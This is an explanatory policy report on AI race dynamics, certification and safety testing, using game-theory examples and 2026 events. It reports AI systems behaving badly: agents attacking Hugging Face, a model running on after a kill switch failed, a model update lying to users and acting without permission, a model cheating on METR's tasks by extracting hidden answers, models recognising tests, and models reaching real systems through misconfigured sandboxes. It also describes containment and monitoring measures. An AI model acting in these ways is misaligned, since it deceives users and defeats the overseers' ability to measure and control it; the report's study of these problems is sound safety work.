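Some researchers would slow development without stopping it. A group including Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz published a plan in the autumn, signing in a personal capacity. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that they want auditors inside the leading companies, compulsory reports on how much AI research is automated, and limits on how fast capabilities may grow. They also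 want someone to monitor high-stakes experiments, with the power to halt them.

Under this plan Alder could keep training models, and the regulator could intervene before release. But enforcing a speed limit requires an up-to-date measurement of speed. METR took 11 weeks to produce one for a single company that had given the investigators access to its confidential research.

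## Can rules change the incentive to race?

Each of the four positions depends on a guess about how developers respond to one another. The Trump administration expects a company's own interests to keep it careful, while Sanders and Casar expect competition to make companies break any promise. A small invented example shows what would have to be true for each guess to be right, and how large a penalty it would take to change a developer's choice.

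### Two developers and one prize

Suppose Alder has a single rival, Birch. Both have nearly finished a model, and each must either wait for a certificate or rush the model out without one. The first to market wins a prize worth 100, representing the customers and investment that go to the leader. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one rushes, it has a 90% chance.

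The winner's model may then cause a serious accident. The risk is 5% if the winner waited and 30% if it rushed. An accident wipes out the prize and costs each developer a further 40, because customers and governments turn against the whole industry.

If Alder and Birch both wait, each one's share of the prize is worth 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 = 47.5 on average. The 5% chance of losing 40 reduces this by 2, to 45.5.

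If Alder rushes alone, its chance at the prize is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 63. The overall risk of an accident is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 27.5%, which lowers each company's expected payoff by 11. Alder ends up with 52. Birch's small chance of winning is worth only 9.5, so it ends up with −1.5.

If both rush, each can expect to gain 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35 from the prize and lose 0.3 × 40 = 12, leaving 23. The table gives Alder's payoff first in each pair.

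| | Birch waits | Birch rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder waits** | 45.5, 45.5 | −1.5, 52 |
| **Alder rushes** | 52, −1.5 | 23, 23 |

Alder does better by rushing whether Birch waits (52 versus 45.5) or rushes (23 versus −1.5). The same is true for Birch, so both rush, and each gets about half of what it would have had if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to wait wouldn't help, because each company would gain by breaking it.

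Suppose the government fines a developer that releases a model without a certificate. Alder compares its gain from rushing with the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. When Birch waits, Alder gains 6.5 by rushing, so an expected penalty above 6.5 is enough to keep both companies waiting once they are both doing so. When Birch rushes, Alder gains 24.5 by rushing too, so the expected penalty must be above 24.5 to make waiting the better choice whatever Birch does.

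If the penalty is between those two figures, the companies are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to wait if, and only if, it expects the other to wait. With a penalty of 15, Alder would get 45.5 if both companies waited and 37 if it rushed while Birch waited. If Birch rushed, Alder would get 8 by rushing too and −1.5 by waiting. Alder should wait only if its managers think Birch is at least 53% likely to wait. An inspector who could confirm that Birch was waiting could therefore lead Alder to wait too, whereas in the original game Alder would rush anyway.

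The required penalties are large. If the prize were worth $10 billion, the lower threshold would be $650 million. Even if the government caught every offender, the FRONTIER Act's civil penalty of $1 million a day would take 650 days to reach that amount, and its penalty of $10 million a day for defying an emergency order would take 65 days.

### When the developers become more afraid

Alder's incentives can also change without any new rule. Suppose the managers of both companies come to believe that an accident would cost each of them 100 instead of 40, and everything else stays the same. If both wait, each now gets 42.5. If only one rushes, it gets 35.5 and its rival gets −18. If both rush, each gets 5.

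Waiting now scores 7 higher than rushing against a rival that waits, but rushing still scores 23 higher than waiting against a rival that rushes. The changed belief about danger has produced an assurance game on its own, but a fragile one, because Alder would have to be about 77% sure that Birch would wait before waiting made sense.

The switch happens once the accident cost passes about 69. To make Alder wait even when Birch rushes, the cost would have to pass 1,020, more than ten times the prize. The figure is so high because Birch has already created most of the danger. If Alder joins in, the risk of an accident rises only from 27.5% to 30%. So even very frightened managers may carry on if they are convinced that their rival will. Anthropic gave a similar reason for doubting a pause by one company, which it said "would change who the front-runner is", according to Felstead (2026), in *Can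 Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

### Published models of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which any number of teams each choose a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner then avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival.

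Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − 0.2. With enmity of 0.5, the follower gets 0.5*s* by letting the leader win. The two options are equally good when *s* is 0.4, so the follower will overtake a leader that chooses a higher level. At 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, so that each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a catastrophe, the chance rises to 80%.

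"Racing to the Precipice" also finds that extra teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, it finds that information about capabilities increases the danger too, because teams that know how close their rivals are cut safety further. This complicates the case for disclosure. Alder could speed up if it learned how good Birch's model is, but slow down if it learned that Birch is waiting for a certificate.

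*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) examines when regulating a race would help. In its model, companies develop AI over many rounds, either safely or faster but carelessly, and copy whichever approach has earned the most. Careless companies risk losing everything. In a short race for a large prize, where careless companies move *s* times as fast, safety gives companies a higher average payoff once that risk exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, but they drift towards safety on their own only once it exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). If carelessness makes a company 1.5 times as fast, those thresholds are 33% and 78%.

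In the model, regulation helps when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Above that range, companies learn to be cautious without it, and below it, regulation slows them down for too little benefit. In longer races, under some conditions, welfare would even improve if companies took more risks. But "welfare" here means only the companies' own payoffs. It leaves out harm to others, such as a hospital that loses its records in an AI-assisted attack, and including that harm would lower the level of risk at which regulation becomes worthwhile.

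In a later paper, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2021), Han and colleagues compare penalties with rewards. They find that penalties can suppress innovation where the risk doesn't justify them, whereas rewarding safe companies avoids that problem in several scenarios. But somebody has to pay for the rewards, and a modest reward may not influence a developer pursuing a prize as large as the one in the AI race.

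*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines how to pay the assessors in Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets. It recommends paying them by default and withholding payment when the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. A bounty for each unsafe developer caught would not keep assessors thorough, because developers behave well under a thorough assessor, which then catches nobody and earns nothing. The assessor cuts back its checks, and the developers become careless again. The recommended scheme requires a government able to discover what its assessors missed, which is hardest for the rare disasters that matter most.

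All these models, including the example of Alder and Birch, assume that the players know the odds. Real managers disagree about whether the risk of a disaster is 30% or close to zero, and the people who run a company may be its optimists. The example also assumes that waiting for a certificate cuts the risk from 30% to 5%. If the tests behind the certificate were poor, both companies would lose time without reducing the risk.

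The example also treats the companies as equals. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the players may differ. In one of its four outcomes, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. The laggard stops only once it believes a catastrophe would cause heavy losses. Among companies, the second or third developer might therefore be harder to restrain than the first.

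Developers also make decisions repeatedly, which could help because Birch can punish Alder next year for cheating this year. But earlier decisions also constrain later ones. According to a commentary in Common Dreams, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80% of that. Waiting will cost a company with such large commitments more than it costs Alder.

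### Levers that change the payoffs

A government can influence Alder's choice in ways other than a fine. The table changes one number at a time in the original example, where an accident costs each company 40.

| What changes | Both keep waiting once they have started | Waiting is best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty for rushing | Above 6.5 | Above 24.5 |
| Share of the prize open only to certified models | Above 10% | Above 70% |
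| Extra damages for the developer whose model causes the accident | Above 27 | Above 169 |
| Lone rusher's chance of winning | Below 79% | Below 67% |

Certified deployment works mainly through market access. A complete ban on selling uncertified models denies a developer that rushes the whole prize, well above the 70% needed. A ban in a single country removes only that country's share. Unlike a fine, a ban doesn't require the government to guess how much a launch is worth, because the developer loses the sales themselves.

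Government purchasing could change the incentive in the same way, but more weakly. If public agencies accounted for more than a tenth of the prize and refused to buy uncertified models, each company would have reason to keep waiting as long as the other did, but not to wait alone. A certificate also gives purchasing officers a definite requirement to write into contracts. Even investors struggle to recognise good safety work. In the survey of venture-capital practitioners that Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite, only 27% said they had in-house expertise on responsible AI. The policy would have little effect on a developer that sold mostly to consumers, and it would fail if the purchasing agency wanted fewer safeguards.

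Liability has the advantage of falling on the company at fault. If Birch is waiting, this advantage is small, because either extra damages of 27 or a rise of about 29 in the loss both companies share would keep Alder waiting too. If Birch is rushing, the advantage is much larger, because stopping Alder from rushing would take extra damages of more than 169 or a rise of 980 in the shared loss. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds that liability grows with what a product does, whereas the cost of an audit is fixed. But damages of 169 would exceed the whole prize, and Alder might go bankrupt before paying them.

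Compulsory insurance would deal with part of that problem. To cover damages of 100, an insurer would have to charge at least 30 for a model with a 30% risk of an accident and 5 for one with a 5% risk, so a company that rushed out a riskier model would pay more before the launch. Insurers would need a way to tell the two models apart, which a certificate could provide, but they have no long record of AI accidents to base prices on. The Common Dreams commentary raises a more basic problem, which is that insurance and compensation funds assume money can repair the harm afterwards, and it can't if the catastrophe is large enough.

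Access to computing power affects how far ahead a company can get by rushing. If data-centre owners refused to run uncertified models, Alder would have to find other machines, and Birch might finish its review in the meantime. Relying on the owners' goodwill would be unwise because some of them have a financial interest in AI developers. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic. A law could require all data-centre owners to refuse uncertified models.

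A faster review has the same effect, since the rusher's head start is only as long as the wait for a certificate. If the agency could issue a sound certificate in two weeks instead of eight, a lone rusher might win 65% of the time instead of 90%, and neither company would need a fine to make it wait. Spending on examiners can therefore partly replace a penalty.

The remaining option is an agreement that takes effect only once everyone has signed. Alder and Birch could each sign a contract to wait, with a penalty of 30 for breach. If Birch refuses to sign, the contract never starts and Alder is no worse off. If both sign, each gets 45.5 instead of 23. Anthropic has made a conditional offer of this sort. Felstead quotes an essay in which the company says it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. With five or six companies, though, requiring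 every signature lets the least willing company block the contract, while requiring only most of them leaves any company that doesn't sign free to rush.

### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Alder makes the same choice in the example when it declines to take −1.5.

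The employees' July letter made the same complaint on behalf of the whole industry, arguing that competitive pressure prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. According to The AI Daily Brief, its signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's Shengjia Zhao.

Yet within weeks, companies did slow down unilaterally. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended part of its reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported on August 31 that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that an automated kill switch failed on September 20 and a model ran for more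 than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Within days, OpenAI paused training of its latest models.

On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to a model it had launched that month. Fladgate reports that internal tests had found the update adept at lying to users. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Common Dreams reports that Amodei said more recently that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

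Most of these pauses followed trouble in the company's own systems and lasted weeks, so they don't show that the race had ended. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra while it gave up the update, so it lost much less than Alder would by missing a launch. In September, Anthropic declined to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release, which Fladgate calls a first for a major model. The record suggests that developers will accept a short delay when they have seen something alarming, but not that they will accept an open-ended one while a rival carries on.

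### We Must Pace the Frontier

On September 12, Amodei (2026) proposed a remedy in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that AI now does enough of the work of building its successors to advance faster than people's ability to control it. He fears that a more capable version of the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet within six to 12 months. He writes that spending an extra year or two on safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

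He proposes three steps. Each company would first give outside evaluators employee-like access, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

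Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes what the second step might involve. Once a model showed a given ability, such as breaking into software without help, it would have to meet specified safety requirements before its developer could release it or develop it further. Companies might also limit the computing power they used or the share of research they handed to AI. The safety requirements come close to certified deployment, except that the companies would set the standard together.

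In the example, embedded evaluators give Alder information about Birch's conduct. That information can be enough to produce cooperation in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) considers the first step credible because Anthropic gives up money and confidentiality by taking it, and notes that the other two would also bind its competitors. Amodei openly favours regulation of all American frontier developers because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

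Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also endorsed the essay, though doing so did not commit them to anything. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow down, but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with the call for coordination, arguing that developers already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace.

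David Sacks made the fullest version of Zuckerberg's argument. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, saying that their two companies had a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He argued that they already faced huge product liability if a model enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that customers punished unpredictable models.

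Sacks may well be right that the private cost of an accident has risen. If it has risen from 40 to 100, Alder and Birch would both be better off if both waited, but each would wait only if it trusted the other to wait. For his advice to work without assurance about the rival, the cost would have to be more than ten times the prize, or the liability more than the prize. His point about the duopoly is stronger, because two companies can watch each other more easily than six can, but it depends on the others staying too far behind to exploit a pause.

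In response to the suggestion that companies should simply behave well, Amodei wrote in November that no one should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves as a complete solution (discussed in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He wants regulation in addition to liability, and thinks complying with the rules should not protect a company from being sued.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also describes a way to influence other companies without a law. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies take much more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". The effect is plausible because researchers are scarce, but the evidence is his own account, and thezvi suspects that some candidates praise the practice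 mainly to get the job. Amodei admits that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up everyone else.

Anthropic's record on federal legislation gives critics a better reason to doubt it than the tension in that theory. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI praised the November essay but wrote that the company must "be judged on the basis of its actions". The only federal bill Anthropic had promoted, its October draft, contained little of what Amodei was now recommending. A developer trapped in a prisoner's dilemma ought to want a strong law that binds its rivals too, so whether Anthropic supports the next strong bill will be a better test of its position than another essay.

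### The antitrust dispute

If Alder and Birch agreed to wait, they would be competitors jointly holding back their products. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most cooperation between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. But they treat a bare agreement to limit output as illegal, whatever its justification.

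Felstead applies this to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause, other developers would pause work on similar models, and everyone would resume once the danger was under control. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to pause. It grows if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and is greatest if the companies make binding commitments to one another. The notices, inspections and penalties that would keep companies to a pause would also be good evidence of an illegal agreement.

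Safety might not be a defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to an argument about catastrophic risks from AI. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the possibility of years of litigation, including private suits for triple damages.

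Amodei therefore asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Three days later Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies seeking an antitrust exemption and new regulations together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. He objected that the regulations would keep out new competitors while the exemption would let existing companies cooperate, a combination he called "moat-digging".

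AI companies may not need an antitrust waiver to work together on safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do so, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any developer who had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security.

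The Justice Department and the FTC said in a 2014 statement that sharing technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to violate antitrust law. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on release dates or the pace of development. A pause would require such an agreement. By October the AI companies were seeking a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

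Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, because a safety agreement and a cartel would both raise the payoffs of Alder and Birch from 23 each to 45.5. The difference is whether everyone else becomes safer or merely pays more for older models. Outsiders could more easily tell the two apart if the companies didn't choose what triggers a pause, how long it lasts or who takes part. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to leaving the rules to "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

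A law requiring certificates would avoid the need for an exemption. Felstead points out that if a statute required developers to stop at specified thresholds, obeying it would plainly not be a conspiracy. Alder and Birch would each be following the law and would not have to agree on anything.

That answers half of Ferguson's objection, but the other half, about new competitors, depends on how the law is written. In August, Amodei responded to similar accusations by saying that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). Most current bills do exempt small developers, but a challenger loses the exemption when it becomes large enough to threaten the leaders. AI Central also warns that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model can pass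 it. A public agency could reduce that influence by writing the standard itself, if it had the staff.

Until Congress passes such a law, the agencies could at least publish guidance on which kinds of pause they would consider lawful. In December 2024, the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and it had not replaced them by July 2026. New guidelines would make companies less afraid of the Justice Department, but wouldn't stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing. Under Sen. Schiff's bill, officials would receive written notice of an agreement to delay, but the companies would still decide what it contained.

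## Can present tests support a certificate?

The Alder and Birch example assumed that a certificate makes an accident much less likely. That is true only if an assessor can find most of a model's dangerous faults before release.

Assessors could draw on evaluations, safety cases or mathematical proofs. In an evaluation, testers give a model tasks and record what the model does. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A proof shows that a system obeys a rule for every input within defined limits, including inputs nobody has tried. Developers' safety plans rely heavily on evaluations, as *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out, so any certificate in the next few years would probably rest mostly on them.

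### Finding danger and ruling it out

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as finding an unknown flaw in a bank's software and exploiting it. Testers often switch off the model's safeguards to see its full ability. A model that breaks into a copy of the bank's network has the skill, but failing doesn't prove that it lacks the skill, because the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time, and a criminal might get better results from it.

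Other evaluations measure how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm, which is how Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation. These also give clearer evidence against a model than for it. According to the press report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, GPT-6.1 Astra, the update that OpenAI abandoned in September, lied to users and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI didn't need an exact failure rate to see that the update was worse than the model already on sale. To certify the update, an assessor would have had to show that such failures were rare, which takes much more evidence.

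### Thirty thousand trials

Alder needed about 300 failed attacks to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in a hundred succeed. If its regulator wanted fewer than one in 10,000, the same calculation would call for about 30,000:

(1 − 0.0001)<sup>*n*</sup> < 0.05, so *n* > ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

Dividing three by the failure rate gives nearly the same answer. If the model fails once during the run, Alder needs about 47,000 trials to make the same claim. Even this standard isn't especially strict, because a model that received a million harmful requests a month could meet it and still answer almost 100 of them.

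Computers can run 30,000 short conversations quickly. The main obstacle is that the calculation assumes the trials are independent. If Alder runs 300 different attacks 100 times each, it may learn little more from the 30,000 results than from the first 300, because an attack that fails once will often fail every time. Alder might then be justified in claiming only that fewer than one in a hundred attacks would succeed.

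The trials also have to resemble real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that could work on a problem for a long time. When some employees began using it, it failed in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and restored limited access. Running the old tests more times would not have helped, because they didn't give the model the same opportunities to go wrong.

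Attackers cause a different problem because they don't choose their requests at random. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, an attacker who automates 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker who finds a method that works can also repeat and share it, so an average failure rate may be a poor measure of the danger from a determined attacker.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In June 2026, METR (2026) observed "substantial situational awareness" in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. Anthropic has tried to make tests harder to spot by adding more realistic scenarios to its auditing tool (*Petri 2.0*, 2026). This may help for a while, but running more trials won't help if the model recognises all of them.

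Experts can't easily grade 30,000 conversations, so developers use other AI models as judges. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports Anthropic's warning that such a judge might pass a harmful answer because it came with a safety warning. A judge that misses a random fifth of failures weakens the result only slightly, since a clean run of 30,000 then supports an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 8,000 instead of one in 10,000. But if the judge always misses harmful answers with a warning attached, no number of trials will reveal them. People therefore need to check the judge against human experts on the kinds of failure that matter, not only on average.

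### Measurements that broke down

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a test result can depend on scoring decisions. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

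GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. METR tried three ways of handling these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
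| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures robust. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model.

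METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. That is a reasonable expert judgement, but it is not a finding that a measured value fell below a limit. A law could let assessors certify models on such judgements, though a developer that failed could more easily dispute the result.

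OpenAI had caught and reported the misbehaviour, which somewhat reassured METR. METR thought more worrying tendencies, such as systematically seeking power, would probably also have come to light. It could become more concerned if future models were seen misbehaving much less, because the models might have learned to hide it. METR says traditional testing before release can't distinguish good behaviour from well-hidden misbehaviour. To do that, testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

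Even a carefully run test can measure the wrong thing. A model that refuses every question about suicide will score well if testers count refusals, but it won't help a person who needs it. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic also found results could change with small design choices, such as the order of multiple-choice answers. Tests made of single questions can't detect harm that builds up gradually. In Anthropic's example, somebody claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner, and the conversation turns into planning a romance scam, though each question may look innocent on its own. Anthropic recommends having another AI model play the user and failing the tested model if it answers badly at any point in the conversation.

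Test questions can also end up in training data, which lets a model pass through memorization. Alder's certificate would therefore need new questions, making it harder to compare this year's result with last year's.

Regulators might have trouble deciding which models need the tests. On November 30, OpenAI proposed that developers show adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set level of capability, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The proposal would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of eight, and a lower number means better prediction. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki concedes the values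 are hard to compare between laboratories. They also don't reflect improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI calculates its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. A regulator would need at least to measure every model on the same text with the same software, and even then a model could become more dangerous without its perplexity changing.

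The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, also calls the science of measuring AI safety "still relatively immature" in its brief *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*.

### A certificate for an emergency brake

Present tests are more likely to support a certificate for a system that does one job. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose an approach modelled on aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion operating hours. A public authority would set an acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions to which it applies. The developer would then run statistical tests on the system without inspecting how it works. The system would pass only if the upper limit on its estimated failure rate was no higher than the acceptable rate.

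This separates the political question of how much risk to accept from the technical question of whether a system meets the limit. Levy and Perl compare the authority's choice to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate so that people can get around. The authority would have to announce its limit before the test, and a developer couldn't choose one to suit its results.

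One example is a car's emergency braking system, which must recognise a pedestrian in a camera image. The authority would divide the permitted risk among glare, scratched lenses and electronic noise, weighting each by how often cars encounter it. Testers would make many slightly altered copies of an image that the system classifies correctly, then record the system's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer for each copy. If those scores follow a bell curve, the testers can estimate how often one will be high enough to cause a mistake, even if none of the copies caused one.

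Suppose the scores average 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and a mistake requires a score of 0.5. That is five standard deviations above the average, so if the scores follow a bell curve, the chance of a mistake is about three in ten million. The testers would repeat this for many images, average the results and add a margin in case their sample was unrepresentative.

The method saves effort by relying on the far end of the curve, where the testers have no data. Levy and Perl cite a comparison on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, in which the method came within 1% of exact answers and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. This is useful evidence for failure rates of a few per cent, but if the 1% means a percentage point, an error of that size would be far larger than a target of one in a billion.

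The safety margin is an even bigger difficulty. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula that makes few assumptions about the data. To get a margin of *t* with 99% confidence, testers need about ln 100 ÷ 2*t*<sup>2</sup> images. A margin of one in a billion would require 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> images, which would take a computer about 73,000 years to check at a million images a second. A margin of one in a thousand would require 2.3 million images.

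Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is very conservative. They present the braking example as a proof of concept, report no measured failure rate for an actual car, and leave testing on a deployed system to future work. Their method could plausibly support a modest claim about pedestrian detection, but they haven't shown that it can meet aviation's standard.

A general-purpose model makes almost every step harder. Engineers can list most of what a car's camera will encounter and say what counts as a mistake. Alder's customers can type anything, and whether an answer is a mistake may depend on who asked and why. Levy and Perl found that when testers add random typos to text, a language model's scores often don't follow the bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer holds. They also cite research in which leading models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests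 5% to 20% of the time after small changes in wording.

Above all, Levy and Perl's method treats failures as accidents and excludes malicious attacks, but a certificate for a frontier model would have to deal mainly with people who want help with hacking or biological weapons. Levy and Perl say the governance of general-purpose models remains an open problem.

### A safety case, claim by claim

When no single measurement is good enough, an assessor can ask how several weaker pieces of evidence fit together. The nuclear and aviation industries use safety cases for this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each safety case to a given context, so one for using a model in a bank wouldn't automatically cover the same model in a hospital. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues suggest that developers use safety cases to show whether a system meets the limits in their own safety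 frameworks, which would make those commitments easier to check but wouldn't strengthen weak ones.

OpenAI wants to apply the idea before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, calls for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be full safety cases, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". The guidelines cover only that stage of training, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

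Imagine that Alder must argue that its next model won't break into another company's computers during training, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

The simplest claim is that the model can't hack well enough. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, wrote before February 2025 that such arguments were enough for severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, because existing models lacked the necessary abilities. It expected much more capable models to need other arguments. Frontier developers now need those other arguments for hacking. Alder could still make the simplest claim about a small model, but not about one that resembled Mythos 5.

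So Alder has to claim that the model won't try. OpenAI recommends cleaning the training tasks, penalising models that exploit flaws in them and taking care not to reward cheating by accident. Alder could then test the trained model in a simulation. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in the role of research assistant at an imaginary AI company and checked whether they sabotaged safety research. They also examined whether the models could tell a test from real use, which affects how far a good result can be trusted. An assessor should give Alder's claim limited weight for now, because OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research.

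Alder next claims that the model can't escape even if it tries. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has favoured training frontier models with no live internet access. It also separates the work from the underlying computers and has its strongest models try to escape. An assessor can check much of this directly, because a network connection either exists or doesn't. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models reached real systems because somebody had misconfigured a test that was supposed to have no internet access. The model in training may also be better at escaping than the models that tested the containment. OpenAI addresses this by testing the containment with saved copies of the model taken partway through training, after checking that this is safe.

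If the model does get out, Alder must claim that somebody will notice and stop it. OpenAI proposes live monitoring, an alert to a person on call and an automatic pause. It would also keep the software that grades a model from seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its plans from the monitors. Alder could replay past incidents and count how many its monitors caught. But it would also have to prove that the monitors cover everything, because a live system can't send an alert about activity it doesn't monitor. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and the company didn't find a fourth incident, dating from January, until August. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

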